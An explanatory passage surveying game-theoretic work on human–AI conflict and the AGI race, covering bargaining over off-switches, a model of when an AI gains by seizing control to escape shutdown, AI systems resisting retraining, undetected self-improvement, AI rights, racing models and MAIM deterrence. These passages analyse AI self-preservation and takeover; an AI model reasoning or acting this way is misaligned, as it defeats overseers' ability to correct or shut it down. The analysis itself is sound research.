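The two-round example gives people a reason to attack AI now, while they would almost certainly win, but it leaves out that AI systems may produce much of the future wealth. If the second pot were worth only half as much without them, the early war would be worth 1.08 to humanity instead of 1.44, and peace at 1.28 would be better. People who expect AI to make them rich therefore have less reason to attack it, even if they also expect it to become stronger than they are. People may also expect AI to stay weak, in which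 case they have no reason to fight a preventive war against it.

The commitment problem gets worse if the AI side consists of several parties. A promise from one AI system would not bind the others, and people might reasonably doubt that anyone could enforce it. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems many different designs so that they would find it hard to act together. This might make them less dangerous in a war, but it would also make it harder for them to agree to peace and keep it.

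### Bargaining over the off-switch

Some deals fail because they would change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in the 1967 war. Whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage, so if Israel gave it up in return for a promise, it would be less able to enforce that promise.

A deal over an off-switch has the same problem. People might offer an AI system more computing power if it accepted a reliable off-switch, but once it had accepted, they could take the computing power back and the system could do little about it. A right to self-improvement creates the reverse problem. AI systems might promise to stay peaceful in exchange for that right, but improving themselves would make the promise easier to break.

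Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. This seems too pessimistic given Fearon's argument about gradual shifts. Small improvements, with an inspection after each one, might leave both sides willing to continue. But the inspections would have to work, and an AI system might be able to improve itself undetected.

A model of this problem from the AI system's side comes from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI system earns one unit of reward at each step for as long as it runs. People may shut it down at any step with probability s. Alternatively, the system can take control at the start, pay a one-time cost C, and run forever with no risk of shutdown. Its patience is δ, as in Thompson's model. Taking control pays if

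C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)).

With a patience of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, a system that stays under human control expects rewards worth about 50. Taking control is worth 99 minus whatever the system loses in the process, so the system gains by taking control if that loss is below about 49. A system with a patience of 0.5 would not take control even if it lost nothing by doing so and the chance of shutdown were 50 percent, because it gives too little weight to future rewards.

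The formula illustrates the security dilemma between people and AI. If people worry more and raise the chance of shutdown from 1 to 10 percent, the largest loss the patient system would accept to take control rises from about 49 to about 90. If people could promise never to shut it down, it would have no reason to fight, but they would have no protection if it turned out to be dangerous for some other reason.

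Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make fighting look much more attractive than it is. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient system facing a 1 percent risk would need more than a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt itself caused it no losses. A system that had to defeat several governments to escape shutdown might well have a lower chance than that.

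### Whether to trust or preempt

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI system and leave it running, or preempt it by shutting it down, and the system can cooperate or fight. The table lists people's results first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust** | high, high | very low, value of a takeover |
| **People preempt** | moderate, zero | low, low |

If an AI system would lose by fighting, people can trust it and it can cooperate, and neither side gains by changing course. If it would lose nothing by fighting, Saklakov argues that no stable peace exists. People who know this will shut it down first, and a system that expects this has no reason to cooperate.

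This argument depends on both sides knowing each other's incentives. People would have to guess, and wrongly trusting a system could do far more harm than wrongly shutting it down. In a made-up example, a helpful AI system is worth 10 to people, a successful shutdown 4, and a takeover −100. People then do better to shut the system down if they see more than about a 5.5 percent chance that it will fight. They could therefore shut down a harmless system over a fairly small suspicion. If the system could foresee this, it might start to look for ways to avoid shutdown.

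Saklakov points out that checking an AI system's incentives exactly could take an impractical amount of computation. The mathematical results behind this claim apply to the hardest cases, so testing might still give useful evidence about particular systems. But a test would have to be very good to bring a suspicion below 5 percent and keep it there.

People may also disagree about when to act. A company whose business depended on the AI system might value a shutdown at −20 instead of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, it would leave the system running until the chance of a fight passed 27 percent. If the chance were between 5.5 and 27 percent, the public would want a shutdown but the company would not. Saklakov notes that some groups might keep a system running for economic or strategic advantage, and that groups who distrusted one another might compete to control it. A model with a single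 human player leaves out these conflicts among people, which may be more likely than conflict between humans and AI systems.

Peace could also be harder to keep with several AI systems. Saklakov conjectures that a single system with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict. Systems with different goals might instead report or restrain one another. Saklakov also mentions that people might try to play AI systems off against each other, but does not model this.

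### Keeping a war limited

Wars between states often stop short of total destruction. Both sides in the Korean War avoided some targets and weapons, although neither could force the other to do so. Goldstein describes the choice as a stag hunt, with these results for humanity and the AI side.

| | AI side fights a total war | AI side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
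| **Humanity fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents solve such problems with focal points, choices that stand out to both sides without discussion. For example, people who win a prize only if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons can be a focal point. Crossing a coastline is an obvious act, whereas there is no obvious place to stop halfway across a plain.

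Goldstein thinks that many focal points would be missing between humans and AI. Armies may spare enemy civilians partly because the enemy can spare theirs in return, but AI systems might have no civilians. They might also have no territory, and their data centres may be in human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Even simple retaliation in kind requires both sides to have something similar to lose.

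This is a good argument that such a war would be hard to limit but a weaker one that war would be likely, and Goldstein uses it for both. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The disagreement described earlier, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, prevents a deal if war destroys a fifth of the pot but not if it destroys more than a third. If both sides expected a total war, they might try harder to avoid one. But they would also fear a surprise attack more, and this might outweigh the effect.

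Goldstein proposes several ways to create the missing similarities. People could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or give AI systems physical bodies. They could publish a list that matched each human city with a computing centre of equal importance, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also set aside territory for an AI state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might stay near its borders. An AI state would have a visible border, but it would also give AI systems a base that people could not easily inspect. People would then find it harder to estimate the AI systems' strength, and Goldstein counts that difficulty as another cause of war.

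### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose changing the incentives by giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The purpose is to protect humans, and the proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, an AI system is property. If a system's goals differ from those of the company that owns it, the company has reason to replace or retrain it, and the system has reason to resist. The police and the courts would side with the company. The company benefits from replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk that the system fights back. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs, in which an attack by people includes permanently shutting down or retraining the system.

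| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **People hold back** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack. The payoffs are made up, and they accept that chicken or a stag hunt might describe the situation instead. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

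Threatening an AI system with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might not help either. Under such a right, people could still make the system work for them, but they would have to leave it at least 1,000 for it to prefer obeying to fighting. If a successful attack on a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would then keep 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get if both sides leave each other alone. The system would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that only cost them money.

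A contract not to fight would fail too, since no court would be left to enforce it after a war. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade instead. An AI system might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that agreement. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to destroy the system to get a better deal. Once the system owned something, fines could also deter it from breaking the law.

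In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. Two sides that expect at least 1,667 trades would gain more from trading than from attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06 percent per trade. This condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade every hour but hard to meet if they trade once a year.

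Trade also does not remove the danger of mistrust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a stag hunt. A side that sees a 50 percent chance of attack should risk cooperating only if it expects more than 2,000 trades, worth more than 6,000 in total. They recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. But rights that people could easily have refused may also be easy for them to withdraw.

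They cite encouraging evidence from relations between people. There has been less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the idea that trade reduces conflict, but neither involved a trading partner that might soon no longer need the other.

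Salib and Goldstein think that how long people would have something to offer AI systems depends on what those systems are short of. A system short of advanced chips might hire people to save its chips for harder work, since people do not need advanced chips to live. A system short of energy would have less reason to keep people around, because people use energy too. If both sides could see that trade was about to end, they would no longer expect gains from future trade, and attacking before it ended could look attractive.

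Rights might also bring that date closer. An AI system could spend its earnings on computing power, political influence or weapons, so the trade meant to keep the peace could speed up the power shift. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this objection but reply that rights make little difference for AI systems that are very weak or overwhelmingly strong. For systems in between, they argue that conflict is nearly certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. A delayed war might be harder for people to win, however.

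That reply depends heavily on the situation being a prisoner's dilemma. If the situation without AI rights is a stag hunt, peace is already possible, and giving AI systems wealth could make things worse. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some rights, including the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely and to keep their activities private. They would require AI systems to report how they use computing power, and would set penalties according to how much a violation helped a system become uncontrollable. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which people could live without more easily than AI systems could, if AI systems attacked.

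Such limits would have to hold as the AI systems grew richer, and people might not stay united in enforcing them. A company that earned most of its income by trading with AI systems would have reason to oppose shutting them down and to lobby for looser limits. People who feared the systems might then see that company as the enemy. Trade could make a war between humans and AI less likely but still leave people fighting one another over AI, as de Garis expected.

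## Why do developers and states race toward a technology they fear?

Some people who warn about AGI work for companies that are hurrying to build it. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that society may not be ready for AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions both men to illustrate the opposing pressures on developers.

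Developers and states may race to build AGI out of greed, or because they believe somebody else will build it anyway. Whether that belief justifies racing depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what a rival would do if nobody were racing against them.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level alone determines the risk of disaster. If it chose a level of 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

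A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary between 0 and µ. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and cutting safety can easily decide the race.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these two effects balance when each team's safety is

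s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams would take full precautions. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can't always take full precautions, because the runner-up might overtake it by taking fewer. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to its capability lead divided by e, the level of enmity, at which point the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves the leader with a safety level of only 0.3.

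The table applies the formulas from the paper to a case in which µ is 2. It shows the chance of disaster in percent.

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Teams know only their own | 33 | 67 | 19 | 44 |
| Teams know everybody's | 42 | 67 | 23 | 45 |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and less enmity makes it less likely wherever there is any risk to reduce. More surprisingly, knowledge can give teams reasons to take risks that they would not have if they knew nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it learns its rival is close.

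However, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own.

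Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge. Secrecy might help in some cases, but it also makes trust harder to build. In 2013 they thought real developers were close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now advertise how their models score against competitors' on tests, so that case probably describes developers less well.

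The model leaves out the important choices of dropping out or stopping, although OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents had broken into outside systems. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. Developers who believed that a disaster would kill them and everyone else might take much more care than the model predicts.

### How the danger changes the game

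In a made-up example, two players compete for a prize worth 1, and each can race or hold back. If both make the same choice, each expects half the prize. If only one races, it gets the whole prize and its rival gets nothing. There is no disaster if both hold back, but racing can lead to one, which can be much worse than losing. Each player's expected payoff therefore falls by the chance of a disaster multiplied by L, the loss it would cause.

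| Chance of disaster with one racer / two racers | L | Both hold back | Lone racer / its rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 each | 0.8 / −0.2 | −0.1 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 each | 0.7 / −0.3 | −0.4 each | Chicken |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 each | 0 / −1 | −2.5 each | Holding back is always best |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 each | 0.4 / −0.6 | −0.3 each | Stag hunt |

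Switching from holding back to racing gains a player half the prize, whatever the other player does, but the danger it adds varies. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing adds an expected loss of 0.2 if the other player holds back and 0.4 if the other player races. Both are less than the 0.5 gained, so racing is always the better choice. With L at 3, the added losses are 0.3 and 0.6, so racing is better only if the other player holds back. With L at 10, holding back is always better.

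In the stag hunt, a single racer creates most of the danger. Racing adds an expected loss of 0.6 if the other player holds back but only 0.2 if the other player races. Each player would therefore hold back if it could count on the other to do so, but would race if the other did.

The players, choices and prize are the same in all four games, so the players' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are in. Two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts L at 10 and the other at 2, the first holds back and the second races alone. Convincing only one government that AI is dangerous could therefore change who builds it without stopping it from being built.

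### RAND's models of two countries

Abraham and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND model a race between two countries to develop AGI, which one of them is certain to do. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. The winner receives A, and the other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

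A country that accelerates alone therefore improves its expected result by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before it pays the cost. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the loss from accelerating is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, the two countries are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in this case a stag hunt. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and a slower country has a 20 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, a gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the loss is 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. If the loss is 3, each prefers the baseline pace as long as it expects the other to choose it too.

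Even the prospect of huge harm does not rule out a race in this model. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other may as well accelerate too. The model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which also rules out a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues say that changing this assumption could change the game. The assumption seems doubtful, since a lone racer can take precautions that it might drop if a rival were close behind. The leader in the precipice model behaves this way.

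In a second version of the model, the countries can change pace from round to round. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns on the AI they already have. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat can keep both at the baseline pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the returns from restraint are high enough in the meantime. With the numbers above, a cost of 1 and equal returns at either pace, the threat works only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 56 percent.

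A round in this model is effectively the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Countries that watch each other closely can therefore hold back for longer, but holding back gets harder as AGI starts to look imminent. It would be harder still if racing led to better products along the way, which seems likely.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China and reaches a bleaker result. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the model both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once the model includes dangers that build up over time,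 such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others.

Repeated play can help restrain the race in one RAND paper but makes it worse in the other, perhaps because a "wonder weapon" would leave the loser no later chance to punish the winner. In both papers, shared danger makes restraint possible. Countries therefore tend to hold back when they fear the technology itself and to race when they fear that a rival might get it first.

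### The case for racing

People can favour racing without believing that superintelligence is safe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race, but in *The Manhattan Trap* they illustrate the argument for one with numbers. In their example, an American government is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, which would leave the United States at China's mercy or everyone at the mercy of a system that nobody controlled. If the government thinks all these outcomes are equally bad, then by this reasoning it should build the system, because 10 percent is less than 20.

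The result depends on how much worse losing control would be than Chinese dominance. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back then means a 2 percent chance that somebody loses control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Holding back is better if dominance is less than about 44 percent as bad as losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view of a similar question. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

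The calculation also treats China's 20 percent chance as fixed, but an American programme might prompt China to start its own, and American restraint might make that less likely.

Another argument is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The precipice model partly supports this argument. When the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 allows full precautions.

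Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to let the United States pull ahead without attacking it. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also requires a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last objection seems the strongest, because a government that raced out of fear of China might always find a reason to extend its lead instead of using it for safety.

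The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed, arguing that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Her argument appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly with RAND. The contributors debate whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. If the uncertain period is more dangerous, there is a case for getting through it quickly.

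Goldstein's account of war partly supports this, because two sides that know their odds of winning are less likely to fight over mistaken estimates. But in the precipice model, teams generally take more risks when they know their position in the race. More certainty could therefore make war less likely and an AI disaster more likely.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the argument for racing on its own terms. They grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They then argue that if these assumptions were true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

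A rival government that understood the stakes would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack it. If the rival did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. The project would be hard to keep secret. Even the wartime atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union, and the huge data centres that superintelligence would probably require are easy to see. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but its confidence would imply a close race, in which nobody would have much time for safety.

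Superintelligence would also have to improve very quickly to bring a decisive advantage, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on a weaker version might fail on a stronger one. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be among the worst accidents possible.

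Even a system that stayed under control could endanger the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this problem worse because the work has to be fast and secret, so Americans who raced to protect their democracy from China could lose it to a coup at home.

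Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. A state could reasonably hold back without being certain that its rival was doing the same. In the single-choice RAND model, a country does better to hold back if its confidence in its rival's restraint is greater than the gain from accelerating alone divided by the cost. With a gain of 1.8, it needs 60 percent confidence if the cost is 3, but only 10 percent if the cost is 18. Inspections therefore don't need to be as reliable when both sides think racing is more dangerous.

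Arms control often fails because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal its other military secrets. This problem is smaller if the banned technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not essential to the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project would meet both. States could watch for such a project with satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices built into chips.

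That is probably too optimistic. Companies train general-purpose models to sell, and a dangerous system might look much like their next product until late in its development. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

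*The Manhattan Trap* also addresses only people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden dominance. Many governments and companies pursue AI for other reasons, such as economic growth and profit. Katzke and Futerman say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But the two goals require many of the same chips and researchers, so a rival might not know which one the country is pursuing. And a government that saw only a tiny chance of losing control could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, where trusting its rival to hold back would not be enough to keep it from racing.

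Rendall and colleagues object to a race because the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also divert money and time from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to do such research together.

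The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably had no chance of building AGI, so there are likely far fewer serious competitors.

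Some precautions do not require a treaty. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on preventing misalignment in the same way. This would help only if rivals used what they received, and a country might still avoid precautions that slowed it down.

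A country can also try to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make the AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, this could raise the value of coming second and so reduce the gain from accelerating. A rival might still see the military preparations as a threat, which is the usual security dilemma.

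### Is China racing, and does race talk matter?

Much of the case for racing assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence of this in what China says or does. Neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models.

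Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and can benefit from policies that favour competition over regulation. A company with a selfish reason to warn about China may still be right, but its motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence.

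The United States has not always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This fits poorly with the belief that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the world. Officials might not believe this, or they might believe it but give in to commercial pressure.

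But the evidence on China is thin. It mostly concerns what China says and does in public, and a government that was racing secretly might look the same. Intentions can also change. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Competition between Chinese companies might also move them towards superintelligence even if their government never decides to race. Nobody seems to have shown that China is racing to superintelligence, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it has no such plans.

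Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could create one. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders take such statements seriously, they may decide they have to compete even if they had not planned to. The United States could then cite China's response as proof that it had been right. This is plausible, since both RAND's prisoner's dilemma paper and *The Manhattan Trap* conclude that a country will want to race if it expects its rival to.

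The effect of race talk depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma it makes little difference, because both sides race anyway. In a stag hunt it can start a race that neither side wanted. In a game of chicken, a government that convinces its rival it will race no matter what may get the rival to hold back, so some race talk could be a deliberate tactic. But a government that talks this way because it thinks it is playing chicken could cause a race if its rival thinks they are in a stag hunt.

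## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A state losing a race to superintelligence could try to catch up or sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would choose sabotage. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower expected devastating retaliation for any nuclear attack.

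### How MAIM is meant to work

A rival's superintelligence project is frightening whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival may gain a lead that nobody else can close, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that no superpower would accept this. If it fails, everybody may suffer. Hendrycks and Khoja warn of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight. They think the result may be beyond any state's control, so even the rival's allies would be alarmed.

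Attacks could escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rivals' projects. If it found one that worried it, it could sabotage the work covertly, perhaps disguising the damage as a technical fault, and then launch open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies would come last and could lead to a wider war. Ideally none of this would happen, because each state would hold back, expecting its rivals to wreck any project that got too far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that both sides would then slow down, so it does not count MAIM as a form of racing.

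Deterrence requires a clear red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's views rather than the whole institute's. With AI, states would have to see how far a rival had progressed, know roughly how much progress would trigger an attack, and believe that the attack would follow. The threat would also have to be limited to rivals that crossed the line, because China would gain nothing by holding back if it expected the United States to attack its data centres anyway. The paper concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

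The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce a rule that many countries had agreed on, whereas under MAIM each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

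### Would the threat be clear and believable?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that this clear red line helps to make nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM has nothing like it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later piece by Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step ever looked worth a war.

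Delaney also gives the main replies. A vague red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A state could also show where its red line was by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. These replies seem right, but the comparison with aircraft makes MAIM look stronger than it is. Radar operators can see a plane cross a border, whereas a government may learn only months later that its rival's AI has started to improve itself.

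AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might attack an ordinary commercial project if it overestimates a rival's progress, or do nothing until it is too late if it underestimates that progress. Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, because American laboratories probably lack the security to keep Chinese spies out. But he also notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have accurate reports about an American project and still fail to see its significance.

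Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis have questioned whether governments have the foresight to consider such drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will be aware of the stakes. The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI when they met in May 2026, which gives this reply some support, though discussing AI is very different from planning to attack a nuclear power over it.

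China would also have to fear an American reply. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war, and the United States could see an attack on its data centres as an attack on its whole economy. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, partly because states already launch cyberattacks on one another. The United States might not take Chinese threats seriously, because China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

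Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he sees about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of the first two is about 42 percent, which is high for attacks on a nuclear power, but his definition includes cyberattacks that cause a six-month delay.

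The United States might not back down, since its politicians might refuse to look weak. It could instead move its work into underground data centres or spread training across many sites. Delaney thinks a deal is more likely because the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return. The deal would depend on inspections.

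Even if MAIM is likely, it may not be desirable. Delaney compares a future in which the United States and China slow down together with one in which the United States races ahead alone. In a made-up example, a shared future is worth 0.7 and an American-led one is worth 1, but only if someone works out how to control superintelligence. Slowing down raises the chance of this from 30 to 80 percent. Slowing down is then worth 0.56 and racing 0.3, so MAIM is better as long as its chance of ending in a nuclear war, worth 0, is below about 46 percent. If the chance of success when racing is 60 percent instead of 30, racing is worth 0.6, and MAIM is worse even with no risk of war. People who agree about how Chinese and American leaders would act could therefore still disagree about whether MAIM is desirable, because they disagree about how hard it is to control superintelligence.

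### How the odds depend on what leaders believe

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also examine MAIM in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A separate RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines more generally whether AGI could tempt states into war. It considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash (2025) had reached the same conclusion in a working paper that May, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

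This contradicts Delaney's figures less than it seems to, because a cyberattack that ruined a training run could count towards his 42 percent without starting a war. But there is a real disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who treat MAIM as the situation states are already in.

The RAND study uses four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The last one matters because a government that expects to fight eventually may prefer to do so while it is still strong. "Conflict" here includes cases where a rival becomes strong enough to make extreme demands without fighting.

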